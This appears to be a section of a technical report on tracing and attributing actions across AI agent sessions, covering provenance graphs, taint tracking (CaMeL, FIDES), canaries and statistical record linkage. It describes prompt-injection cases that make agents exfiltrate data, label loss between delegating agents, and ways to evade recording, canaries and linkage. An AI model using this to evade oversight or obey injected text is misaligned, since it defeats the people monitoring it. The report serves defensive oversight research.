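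Researchers have since tried larger units. *MPI* uses annotations in a program to mark high-level tasks, and produced cleaner graphs than BEEP with less overhead. *ProPatrol* (2018) starts a unit when the user does something, such as opening an email, and *HADES* (2024), which follows attacks across machines, uses the logon session as its unit. All three are meant to make the graph small enough for a person to read. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) cites a survey in which technical managers wanted roughly 10 to 100 links, while real graphs can exceed a million.

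### What the unit should be for an agent

An AI agent's activity is harder to divide into separate units than a browser's. How Firefox handles a click mostly doesn't depend on the pages it loaded earlier. But a language model receives its whole context every time it runs, so anything the agent has read that is still in its context could affect its next action, and some of the dependencies in the "explosion" are therefore real.

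Suppose an agent works through ten turns, each consisting of one user message and everything the agent does before the next message. In each turn, the agent reads 20 new files and then writes five.

| Unit | What a written file appears to depend on | Possible links |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Every file the agent has read so far | 5,500 |
| Turn | The 20 files it read in the same turn | 1,000 |
| Tool call | Only what that call itself read | 0 |

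Treating each tool call as a separate activity gives the smallest graph but loses the most important link in the three-agent example. The call that saved copy.sh only wrote down text that the model had composed, and the server list reached that text through the model's context. Adding the model call to the graph as a separate activity restores the link, but it also brings back the 5,500 links, because the input to a model call is the whole context.

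The turn is a reasonable compromise for a coding assistant that takes frequent instructions. It fails if the agent reads something in turn 2 and acts on it in turn 9. It also doesn't help with an agent that works alone for a day, because the whole day is one turn. A sub-agent's task is often a better unit because it has its own context, a definite start and end, and a stated purpose.

No single grouping seems right for every agent, so an operator should log every tool call and model call and choose a grouping later. Keeping weak links between units also makes sense. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that starts a new unit with each independent prompt. If a file from an earlier unit has influenced the session, the tool stores a pointer to that unit without merging the two. An investigator can begin with the small graph and follow the pointers if it doesn't go back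 far enough.

### Provenance systems built for agents

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C's PROV standard to AI agents. An AI agent is a type of PROV agent, each tool use or model call is an activity, and prompts and responses are entities. The record of a model call includes the model's name, provider and settings. If a tool relied on a model's answer, PROV's wasInformedBy relation connects the tool use to the model call.

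Souza and colleagues tried their method on a workflow that imitates the control of a metal 3D printer. After each layer, an agent chooses how to print the next one, so a bad decision can affect later layers. They showed how the graph answers five questions, such as which prompt and response led to a surprising decision at layer 2, and which later steps a decision influenced. They did not report how much the recording slowed the workflow, and nobody tested the method with an agent that was trying to avoid being recorded.

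An agent might not find it difficult to avoid being recorded. In PROV-AGENT, a developer marks each tool in the code, but an agent with command-line access can start programs that no developer marked. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) describes the same gap on supercomputers, where agents act directly through the command line and the job scheduler, leaving no natural point at which to record provenance. Investigators cannot rely on where the work happened either, since 44,073 jobs on one shared cluster used the same working directory.

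Other tools watch from the operating system, as BackTracker did. Bao and colleagues' tool runs in the kernel, the core of the system, and labels any file the agent writes with the number of the current prompt. In one test, an agent wrote a script and scheduled it to run every hour. The system's scheduler later started the script, which opened a connection for an attacker, and the tool traced the connection back to the prompt. In the other test, one session planted a command in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions, and a separate session later carried it out. The tool linked the two sessions through the file, as an investigator would need to do for agents A and B. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often the tool makes false links or misses real ones. *Agent-Warden* (2026) also tracks processes and files in the kernel, including work that runs later.

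A tool that monitors only the system has the opposite problem, because it records processes but not which agent requested them. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) keeps the agent software's reports separate from the machine's own records, and links a reported command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits. Wong and Chen argue that a false link can do more damage than an acknowledged gap, since it may blame one agent for another's action. However, their tests showed that if the true process is missing from the record, an unrelated one can look like the only match.

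The cost of these systems varies widely:

- Recording every agent decision, model exchange, code run and computing job added under 1 percent to running time on a plant-imaging platform, according to *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (2026).
- Bao and colleagues measured between 4.5 and 8 percent on three coding tasks.
- Wong and Chen measured between 62 and 409 percent, using a collector that also runs on Windows and macOS. It samples the machine at intervals, so it can miss a process that starts and finishes between two samples.

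*LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) reduces the overhead of recording by holding records back and sending them in batches. This is risky for an overseer, because an agent may be able to alter records that are still waiting on its machine. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* mentions keeping full provenance for high-risk actions and only summaries for the rest. Against a split plan, this would discard detail the overseer needs, because the attacker has divided the work so that each piece looks low-risk.

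Nobody can yet say which of these tools links actions most accurately. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found no benchmark that tests the whole chain of provenance. They also found few systems with any reported protection against tampering.

### Signed histories that travel with a file

A provenance graph usually stays with the organisation that recorded it, even when the files it describes are sent elsewhere. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes a standard for storing a file's history in the file itself. The record, called a Content Credential, contains statements about the file, a claim that ties them to a signer, and a digital signature (C2PA, 2025). One statement holds a hash of the content, and others can list the file's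 "ingredients", which are earlier files and inputs such as the prompt for an AI image. If an agent at one company made an image and an agent at another edited it, someone without access to either company's logs could still see both steps.

Screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file strip out its credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) suggests that a watermark in the image can survive some of this and point to a stored copy of the credential. Most files, however, have no credentials in the first place. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a monitor run by a standards body for the news industry, had found credentials in 15 of 6,845 images by July 2026. Platforms also read credentials inconsistently. In a March 2026 test described in IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, Pinterest recognised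 OpenAI's credentials but not Google's.

A credential that survives can still mislead. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues changed the date on one signed image and the location on another, and checking tools displayed the false details without a warning. They also found that Adobe's tool accepted a signature from a Nikon camera after Nikon revoked the camera's certificate. An image from an Arizona government trial passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed.

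A valid credential is a useful lead for linking agents, but its absence means very little because ordinary handling so often removes credentials. Like a hash chain, a signature covers only the steps that someone recorded, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out.

### Possible flow, actual use and intent

A path through a provenance graph means that information could have flowed from one end to the other, but it does not establish that an agent used it. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (2007) offers a stricter definition, under which an output depends on part of an input if changing that part may change the output. An investigator could apply this to agent B by replaying its session without servers.txt. If the new script still names the same servers, B probably got the list from somewhere else.

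*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system called AttriGuard that uses such replays to judge whether a tool call came from the user's request or from untrusted text the agent had read. But a language model's output varies from run to run, so an investigator would need several replays and access to the same model version. *Agent libOS* treats the links it records only as facts about structure, not about what caused an agent's choice.

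Even proof that B used the file would not show what anyone intended. In one version of the example, a single person holds both accounts and planned the theft from the start. In another, a company's IT staff asked A to list outdated servers and B to write a backup script, and an intruder using account 2 found the script in a shared folder. Both versions produce the same graph. A PROV record can include a plan, defined as a set of steps that agents intend to take, but whoever makes the record needs a source for it. To tell the two versions apart, an investigator would want to read B's instructions and find out who controlled account 2.

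## Following data from one agent to another

In the three-agent example, an investigator who found the stolen archive had to work back through three sessions to reach agent A. Dynamic taint analysis records much of that trail as the data moves. It attaches a label to data entering a system and copies the label to whatever a program computes from that data, so the archive's labels would already identify its sources. Security researchers developed the method for ordinary programs, and language models make it much harder to apply.

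### How taint analysis works

*Dynamic Taint Analysis for Automatic Detection, Analysis, and Signature Generation of Exploits* (Newsome and Song, 2005) describes TaintCheck, a tool for catching attacks on network software. In many of these attacks, an input overwrites an address that the program will later jump to, which makes it run the attacker's code. Such an address should almost never come from the network, so TaintCheck labels all data arriving from the network, passes the label on whenever an instruction copies the data or does arithmetic with it, and raises an alarm if the program is about to jump to a labelled address.

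*All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis* (Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, 2010) describes the general form of a taint policy, which needs rules for introducing, propagating and checking labels. The program below reads a secret number, which is 20 in this run. The label S marks anything derived from that number, and the policy forbids sending labelled data.

| Line | Statement | Value | Label | Rule |
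|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = read_secret() | x is 20 | S | Introduction: data from this source gets S |
| 2 | y = 5 | y is 5 | None | A constant in the program gets no label |
| 3 | z = x + y | z is 25 | S | Propagation: a result takes the labels of its inputs |
| 4 | if x > 10 then w = 1, else w = 0 | w is 1 | None | The value 1 is a constant |
| 5 | send w, then send z | | | Checking: w goes out, and the program stops at z |

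Line 3 is an explicit flow, because the secret is part of the calculation. Line 4 is an implicit flow, because the secret determines which value w receives but isn't used to calculate that value. As a result, w has no label, yet whoever receives w learns that the secret is greater than 10. Newsome and Song point out that a long series of such tests (if x is 0, set y to 0; if x is 1, set y to 1, and so on) copies x exactly without copying its label.

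Watching the program run cannot fully solve this without also analysing the program's text. As Schwartz and colleagues explain, a single run takes only one branch, so it doesn't reveal what would have happened on the other. Newsome and Song considered tracking such tests but decided against it, because ordinary input influences a program's choices all the time.

Missing a flow, as in line 4, is called undertainting. The opposite error, overtainting, is labelling data that doesn't depend on the source. For instance, x minus x is always zero, but the simple rule would still label the result. TaintCheck handles this case but not longer calculations with the same effect. Labels also tend to spread as a program runs, and deciding when to remove one is often harder than deciding when to add one. Yan and Yin surveyed several taint systems and found that every one either missed flows or labelled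 too much.

TaintCheck still did its own job well, raising no false alarms while a name server answered 158,855 real queries, though it slowed programs by between 1.5 and 40 times. After an alarm, it could also follow the labels back to the original network input, because each label pointed to a stored copy of that input, and an overseer of agents needs to be able to trace data in the same way.

### Why language models are a hard case

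Anything in a language model's context may affect its output, so the safe rule is to give every output all the labels in the context. *AgentKernel* (2026) notes that under this rule, one untrusted excerpt from the web marks everything the agent remembers from that session as untrusted. Its system labels each memory item separately instead. The paper acknowledges that this will miss some flows, especially if an attacker writes text designed to blur where an item came from.

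In attribution, the safe rule produces long lists of suspects. If every session reads four files, each written by a different earlier session, the label on a new file could list 84 earlier sessions after three generations (4 + 16 + 64). Perhaps only one of them contributed anything harmful.

Searching for copied text would give shorter lists, but it would miss text that a model has paraphrased. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a web page with a hidden instruction to rewrite a confidential patient note in an analyst's style and include it in a research memo. The memo contains the patient's diagnosis and treatment but none of the note's sentences. In another example, a planted search result makes an agent send its findings to an attacker's address. This is an implicit flow, because the search result influences the agent's action without its text having to appear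 in the findings. Analysing the code for branches can reveal implicit flows in ordinary programs, but this method isn't available for a model because its choices happen inside its network.

Replaying a session without one of its inputs, as suggested for agent B, can test whether that input influenced the agent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) found that repeated runs add too much delay for agents that have to respond quickly. An investigator working afterward has more time, but testing every input to every call would still take a lot of computation.

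### CaMeL and FIDES

Two designs from 2025 make the safe rule more useful by limiting what each model call can read. Both are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in a web page or email as if they came from its user.

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

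1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside data. It writes a short program in Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores each tool's result in a variable, which the planning model never reads.
3. If a step requires reading the data, such as writing a summary, the program passes the variable to another model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter tracks which earlier values each variable depends on, and checks a policy before every tool call.

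Suppose a user asks to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie. The program queries a database, has a model summarise the result and sends her the summary. The interpreter can trace the summary to the database because the model received no other outside data. The safe rule still applies, but to one item instead of a whole session.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) presents FIDES, which keeps the usual agent loop and labels every message, tool call and result. Each label records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. If a tool returns data that would make the context less trusted, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then ask an isolated model about the hidden data and limit the answer to yes or no. The label also records that limit, so a policy can allow an action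 that depends on an untrusted yes-or-no answer but refuse one that depends on untrusted free text. FIDES guarantees control only over explicit flows, so someone watching the order of its tool calls could still learn something about the data.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a plain agent and none against any design with policy checks. The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

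| Design | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Plain agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Many of the failures were intentional. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy is meant to prevent. Others happened because GPT-4o confused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the plain agent with checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16.

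CaMeL reduces task completion less with newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it with five models on AssetOpsBench, in which a lead agent delegates to four specialists. The share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. *SPIDES* (2026), a related design for agents that use a web browser, also raised the cost per task from a range of $0.17 to $0.66 to a range of $0.37 to $1.42, depending on the model.

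### When one agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately does not protect the whole group. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system from three CaMeL agents: a lead agent, one that queries a database, and one that sends messages. They asked the system to send Julie the applicant summary on Slack, and hid in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

The lead agent's interpreter correctly labeled the summary as data from the database, then inserted it into the written instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats whatever the lead agent writes as its user's request, so it trusted the instruction hidden in the summary and sent the email. The researchers call this boundary laundering. The label was lost when one agent gave work to another, which is the moment an overseer most needs to record.

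Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each delegation separate fields for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its labels when it reaches the next agent. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with separate CaMeL agents, and never with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

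*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) analysed different ways an operator can arrange the agents, and found that restricting sensitive tools to particular agents can reduce the loss. The analysis did not involve running any models.

### Using labels for attribution

To use these designs for attribution, an overseer would have to change several things.

Labels would have to cover text that users supply. CaMeL and FIDES trust the user and treat outside content as the threat. When a plan is split across sessions, the user may be the attacker and can paste one session's results into the next as an ordinary request. Those results need a label giving the account and session they came from.

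Labels would also have to identify the data's sources, which "untrusted" doesn't do. Costa and colleagues mention a suitable label, the set of people who could have written the data. If A, B and C could edit one document and B, C and D could edit another, anything made from both gets the label A, B, C and D. For agents, the set could contain instances and accounts.

The check before a tool call could log the label instead of blocking the call. A plain agent could then work as usual, which avoids the loss in completed tasks. But a plain agent's labels cover its whole context, so they grow quickly. An overseer who wants shorter labels has to restrict what each model call reads, as CaMeL does, and accept some of the loss in completed tasks.

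Finally, the log should record data sources even when a security policy may safely ignore them. FIDES can treat a yes-or-no answer as harmless because it is too short to contain an injected instruction. But if one agent answers "yes" when asked whether a server is vulnerable, and another agent then attacks that server, the answer connects the two parts of the plan.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which labels private records with their owner. Before anything leaves the system, an isolated model can compare the outgoing text with the protected records, looking for paraphrases as well as copies. An investigator could shorten a label's list of sources by making the same comparison and setting aside those whose content doesn't appear in the text. This would still miss implicit flows.

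Cai and colleagues designed their system, NeuroTaint, to find the sources of an action after the event. It reads an agent's log and looks for copied text, then for similar meaning. If it finds neither, it asks a model whether the agent would still have acted had the source contained something neutral. The answer is a prediction, since NeuroTaint doesn't run the agent again. On a benchmark of 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow, the results were:

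| System | Real flows found, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 |

The comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage because it reports a flow whenever a path exists and was not designed to judge influence. Cai and colleagues also wrote the benchmark. Most of NeuroTaint's misses came from text that had been paraphrased several times or passed through memory. Its false alarms would matter more in practice, where real flows are rare. If one candidate in a hundred were real, the same error rates would give about eight false alarms for every real flow found.

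### Labels that outlast a session

A label in an agent's working memory doesn't help if the next agent starts with a fresh context. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. TaintCheck also lost labels, because it trusted files by default. When one news server wrote network data to disk and later read it back, the data was no longer labeled.

The answer is to store the label with the data. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell for agents that writes labels into a file's extended attributes, a small space that the file system keeps for notes about the file. Any later command that opens the file through Flowsh gets the label too, even in another session. If the labels named instances and accounts, the three-agent example would look like this:

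| Day | Action | Sources in the label on the new file |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | A writes servers.txt | A, account 1 |
| Tuesday | B reads servers.txt and style.txt, and writes copy.sh | A, B, account 1, the author of style.txt |
| Wednesday | C runs copy.sh and creates customers.zip | All of the above, plus C, account 2 and the customer database |

Account 1 and account 2 now appear in the same label. Editing copy.sh changes its hash, but the label remains if the editing tool preserves labels. However, the label also includes the author of style.txt, who may have had nothing to do with the theft.

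NeuroTaint does the same for an agent's long-term memory, saving the label in an extra field of each entry. In one of its tests, an agent stored a confidential financial forecast and used it in a report three days later, and the saved label connected the two sessions. A ticket in a task-tracking system could have such a field too. These fields need protection because anyone who can write to the memory store could change a label to blame someone else. MemLineage, which also keeps labels with memory entries, stresses that they need cryptographic protection against this.

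Stored labels disappear in several ordinary situations:

- Another company's service usually receives only the file's contents. Extended attributes stay behind when someone emails a file or saves it to GitHub.
- A screenshot turns labelled text into pixels. The harness can label a screenshot that it takes itself, but not a photograph of the screen.
- A person who reads text in one window and retypes it in another leaves no connection that software could record.

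An attacker who runs the orchestrator on private hardware doesn't need any of these. The orchestrator can save an answer from one session and send it to another session under a different account, and the company hosting the model receives plain text with no label.

### Canaries

A canary is a unique string that someone plants in data to recognise it later. Because it is part of the text, it can stay with the text through another company's service or when a person copies and pastes it. *ContextLeak* (2025), which tests whether models reveal private examples from their prompts, uses random strings of 64 characters, long enough to rule out coincidence. If an overseer had planted such a string in servers.txt and it had turned up in a session under account 2, the overseer would have known that the content of that file had somehow reached the session.

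A canary that reappears proves that data passed between agents. Its absence is only weak evidence that none did, because an agent may drop a meaningless string when it summarises, or use the list of servers without copying the line that contains it. An attacker can also remove it. Chocron and colleagues, who planted strings to trace an agent to its owner, tested a filter instructed to find and remove identifiers. With the filter in place, the agent solved far fewer of its tasks.

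Canaries made of ordinary language are harder to filter out. Chocron and colleagues worked patterns of meaning into a page's normal text, and *ContextLeak* also tried false facts, such as "The sun rises in the west." A false fact is more likely to survive a paraphrase, but it is weaker evidence than a random string because someone else could write the same thing. It could also mislead honest readers of a working document.

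If every reader of a file receives the same canary, its reappearance won't reveal which reader passed it on. The overseer can instead plant a different string in each copy and record which instance received that copy. A string that reappears then identifies only the copy it came from, because the instance may have passed the copy on deliberately or someone may have stolen it.

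## Linking records that share no identifier

A canary works only if someone planted it before the data moved. More often, an overseer has two session records with no account, trace identifier, file hash or label in common, and must judge from weaker similarities whether the same campaign produced both. Statisticians developed record linkage decades ago to solve the same problem when matching people across population and medical files. The method also works on agent logs if the overseer knows where its assumptions fail.

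Some records can be linked without statistics. *SMetric* (2026) rebuilt sessions from a log of model requests that had no session identifiers or readable text, only hashes of successive blocks of each prompt. A follow-up request repeats the earlier history, so it begins with the same hashes as the previous request, and its turn number is one higher. This method links requests within one user's session but can't link separate sessions, because each starts with a new context. Two sessions would share at most the hashes of a common system prompt, which would also appear in the sessions of every other customer of the same product.

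### The Fellegi-Sunter method

In 1969, Fellegi and Sunter, in *A Theory for Record Linkage*, set out the method that most later work builds on. Both worked at Canada's national statistics bureau. For each pair of records, it goes like this:

1. Compare the records field by field and write down the results, such as "network block agrees, start time disagrees". This list is the comparison vector.
2. For each field, find the m-probability, which is the chance that the field agrees if the records truly belong together, and the u-probability, which is the chance that it agrees if they don't.
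3. Give each field a match weight. If the field agrees, the weight is log2(m/u). If it disagrees, the weight is log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. Each unit of weight doubles the odds of a match.
4. Add up the weights.
5. Compare the total with two thresholds. Above the upper one, the pair is a link. Below the lower one, it is a non-link. In between, it is a possible link, and a person reviews it.

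Adding the weights is valid only if the fields are independent of one another, both among true matches and among non-matches. Adding them lets an overseer use far fewer numbers. For ten fields that either agree or disagree, an overseer needs only 20 weights, instead of one for each of the 1,024 possible comparison vectors.

A missing field gets a weight of zero because it is not evidence for or against a match. Agreement on a rare value gets a higher weight than agreement on a common one. If a value occurs in a share f of all sessions, the probability that both sessions in a pair contain it is about f × f for unrelated sessions and about f for matching ones. The ratio of the second probability to the first is 1/f, and the weight is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio. Agreement on a file name found in one session in 100 therefore has a weight of 6.6, and agreement on one found in one session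 in 10,000 has a weight of 13.3.

### A worked example

Suppose a log holds 10,000 sessions, and 20 of them belong to one campaign. The overseer compares pairs of sessions on four fields. The "rare string" is any unusual text that appears in both sessions, such as a server address or an invented file name. All the probabilities are invented.

| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
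|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rare string | 0.6 | 0.0001 | log2(6,000) = 12.55 | log2(0.4/0.9999) = −1.32 |
| Same network block | 0.9 | 0.05 | log2(18) = 4.17 | log2(0.1/0.95) = −3.25 |
| Started within ten minutes | 0.7 | 0.02 | log2(35) = 5.13 | log2(0.3/0.98) = −1.71 |
| Similar tool habits | 0.8 | 0.1 | log2(8) = 3.00 | log2(0.2/0.9) = −2.17 |

If all four fields agree, the total weight is 12.55 + 4.17 + 5.13 + 3.00 = 24.85. That makes a match about 30 million times more likely than it was before the comparison. But it was very unlikely before:

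1. The 10,000 sessions form 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs.
2. The campaign's 20 sessions form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs.
3. The prior odds are 190 to 49,994,810, or about 1 to 263,000, which is close to 2 to the power −18.
4. Adding the weight gives 24.85 − 18.00 = 6.85, and 2 to the power 6.85 is about 115.
5. Odds of 115 to 1 are a probability of 115/116, or about 99 percent.

Now suppose the other three fields still agree, but the rare string disagrees or is missing from the log. The two records are then almost certainly unrelated, even though three agreements would impress most investigators. If the string disagrees, the total is 4.17 + 5.13 + 3.00 − 1.32 = 10.98. Subtracting 18 leaves −7.02, which means odds of about 1 to 130 and a 0.8 percent probability that the records are related. If the string is missing, the field has no weight and the probability is 1.9 percent.

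Counting pairs gives the same answer and may be easier to believe. Among unrelated pairs, one in 10,000 agrees on network block, start time and tool habits by chance (0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1), or about 5,000 of the 50 million. Only 38 of the campaign's pairs agree on those three fields but not on the string.

The next table gives the expected number of pairs for the most useful comparison vectors, with thresholds at 20 and 17.

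| Fields that agree | Total weight | True pairs | False pairs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 24.85 | 57 | 0.5 | Link |
| All but tool habits | 19.68 | 14 | 4.5 | Review |
| All but start time | 18.01 | 25 | 24 | Review |
| All but network block | 17.43 | 6 | 9.5 | Review |
| All but the rare string | 10.98 | 38 | 4,999 | Non-link |

The reviewer receives about 84 pairs, just over half of them real. The rule rejects 87 of the campaign's 190 pairs, including the 38 in the last row. Lowering the second threshold to include those 38 would give the reviewer another 5,300 false pairs.

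### What the theorem guarantees

The overseer first sets limits on the share of unrelated pairs that the rule may link and the share of true pairs that it may reject. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, within those limits, ranking comparison vectors by m/u and cutting the list at two thresholds sends the fewest pairs to human review. In the example, the rule links one unrelated pair in 100 million and rejects 46 percent of true pairs. No other rule based on the same four comparisons could achieve both rates with fewer pairs to review.

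The theorem does not use the prior odds that two sessions match, because its two limits are error rates, one among matching pairs and one among unrelated pairs. An overseer who sets only these rates can get far more false links than expected. A limit of one false link per million unrelated pairs allows 50 false links in a log of 10,000 sessions, which contains about 50 million pairs. If the same campaign were hidden among a million sessions, only 1.1 percent of the pairs that agreed on all four fields would be matches. A large model company would therefore need stronger evidence from its fields than a small one to reach the same confidence.

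The theorem also assumes that the m- and u-probabilities are known, and it does not address how good the fields are. If the fields are weak, even the best possible rule either misses most of a campaign or gives the reviewer too many record pairs to check.

### Blocking

Comparing every pair of records soon takes too much computation, since a log of a million sessions has about 500 billion pairs. The usual solution is blocking, which sorts the records into groups and compares only those within the same group. Fellegi and Sunter's example groups people by the sound of their surname. Blocking treats every pair that spans two groups as a non-link without comparing the two records.

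In the worked example, comparing only sessions in the same network block would cut the comparisons from 50 million to about 2.5 million, but would miss the 10 percent of true pairs that don't share a block, or 19 of 190. A second pass that groups sessions by rare string recovers most of these. It adds only about 5,000 comparisons, because an index of hashed strings finds the matches directly. Together, the two passes miss only the pairs that differ in both fields, about eight pairs (0.1 × 0.4 = 4 percent).

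Blocking saves computing time but adds no evidence. Within a network block, the prior odds are 18 times higher than in the whole log because blocking removes most unrelated pairs. But every remaining pair agrees on the network block, so that field can no longer help separate related pairs from unrelated ones. An overseer who uses the higher odds and still adds the 4.17 for agreement on that field counts the same evidence twice.

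### Estimating m and u without labelled data

An overseer rarely has a large set of pairs known to match. Fellegi and Sunter showed that three independent fields are enough to estimate the probabilities without one. The log gives seven counts: how often each field agrees, how often each pair of fields agrees, and how often all three agree. These give seven equations in seven unknowns (three m-probabilities, three u-probabilities and the number of true matches), which can be solved. Fellegi and Sunter warned that the estimates can vary a lot unless the files are large, and suggested splitting the files at random and comparing the results from each half.

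Later practice mostly uses expectation-maximisation, a general statistical method that handles any number of fields:

1. Guess the m- and u-probabilities and the share of pairs that match.
2. Use the guesses to calculate the probability of a match for every comparison vector.
3. Divide the pairs accordingly. If 100 pairs have a vector with a 30 percent probability, count them as 30 matches and 70 non-matches.
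4. Estimate the probabilities again from these fractional counts. If the matches add up to 200, and 170 of them agree on the network block, the new m for that field is 0.85. The non-matches give the new u in the same way.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

The method finds the two groups of pairs that best explain the log, but neither group is necessarily the campaign. In a model company's log, the largest set of similar pairs probably comes from ordinary users, such as two developers at one firm or two customers of the same app. With 190 true pairs in 50 million, the method is far more likely to learn the traits that colleagues share than those that an attacker's sessions share. Running it only within blocks helps, because true pairs are a larger share of the pairs compared.

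A safer approach estimates the two probabilities separately. Nearly every random pair is unrelated, so a sample of 100,000 pairs from the example would contain a true pair less than half the time. The overseer can estimate the u-probabilities from such a sample, although a u of 0.0001 would rest on only about ten agreements. The m-probabilities can come from campaigns that investigators have already mapped, or from staged ones. Fellegi and Sunter allow weights to be reused on new files only if the process that generates the records has not changed, and for agents that process changes with every new model and attacker.

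### From linked pairs to clusters

A campaign is a group of sessions, so the overseer has to turn linked pairs into clusters. The simplest rule puts sessions in the same cluster whenever a chain of links connects them. This recovers many links that the scoring missed. If session 3 links to session 8, and session 8 to session 15, then 3 and 15 end up in the same cluster even if they have nothing in common.

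False links spread in the same way. If one false link joins two unrelated campaigns of 20 sessions each, the result is a single cluster of 40 sessions. That cluster wrongly joins 20 × 20 = 400 pairs, more than the 380 true pairs in the two campaigns combined. In the worked example, the chance that at least one innocent session joins the campaign is about 0.2 percent if the overseer links only pairs that agree on everything, and about 14 percent if the overseer links every pair scoring above 17.

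Several methods require more than a single link to merge two clusters. Average linkage merges them only if their members resemble one another on average, so one strong pair among 400 would not be enough. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tried average linkage and connected groups, as well as a method that looks for tightly linked communities and one that finds dense regions and leaves the remaining records unassigned. As a simple extra precaution, a person can check every link whose removal would split a cluster in two. These methods work on a finished log, but grouping transcripts as they arrive requires a faster method.

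Pham and colleagues removed the names from real conversations and tested whether clustering could group them by author. They scored the result with BCubed F, which combines two averages taken over all conversations: the share of each conversation's cluster that is by the same author, and the share of that author's conversations that are in the cluster. The standard methods scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for guessing. Merging two campaigns of equal size into one cluster would score 0.67, because each campaign's conversations would all be together but would make up only half the cluster. An investigator can use clusters of this quality to decide where to look, but the clusters are far too mixed to justify suspending accounts.

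### Where agents break the assumptions

**Copies of one model resemble each other.** Sessions from two unrelated users of the same coding agent share the agent's vocabulary, habits and order of trying commands, whereas two strangers in a population file seldom share a surname and a birthday. Suppose most of the 10,000 sessions run the same model in the same harness, so that u for tool habits is 0.6 instead of 0.1. The weight for agreement on tool habits falls from 3.00 to 0.42, and the probability for a pair that agrees on everything drops from 99 to 95 percent. The drop is small only because the pair also shares the rare string, which is such strong evidence. The remedy is to measure u among sessions that use the same model and harness, and to rely more on what the operator supplied, such as targets, file names and instructions, than on what the model wrote.

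**Fields are correlated.** Developers in one office share a network block, start work at the same time and use the same tools. Suppose that among unrelated sessions in the same network block, 20 percent start within ten minutes of each other and half have similar tool habits. The chance that unrelated sessions agree on all three fields is then 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005, which is 50 times higher than if the fields were independent. Assuming independence therefore makes the total weight too high by 5.6, and the true probability for a pair that agrees on everything is about 70 percent.

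Fellegi and Sunter believed their method was "quite robust against departures from independence" where the files contain enough identifying information, but agent logs often don't. Their theory offers a remedy, which is to combine several fields into one. An overseer can treat network block, start time and tool habits as a single field with eight possible results, and measure m and u for each result directly. This needs more data, but it weights the office's sessions correctly.

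**An adversary can deliberately alter any field that is easy to change.** Fellegi and Sunter assumed that errors in records were accidents. An attacker can route each session through a different network and add random delays, and their method will count the resulting differences as evidence against a match. Two sessions with the same rare string and similar habits would then total 12.55 − 3.25 − 1.71 + 3.00 = 10.59, and the probability of a match would be 0.6 percent.

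This happens because the m-probabilities describe a careless attacker. If an attacker picks networks at random, two of its records share a network block no more often than unrelated records do, so m equals u and the field should have a weight of zero whether it agrees or disagrees. If the overseer sets both weights to zero when network and time disagree, the probability rises to about 15 percent, which is enough for a closer look, but more unrelated pairs also get one.

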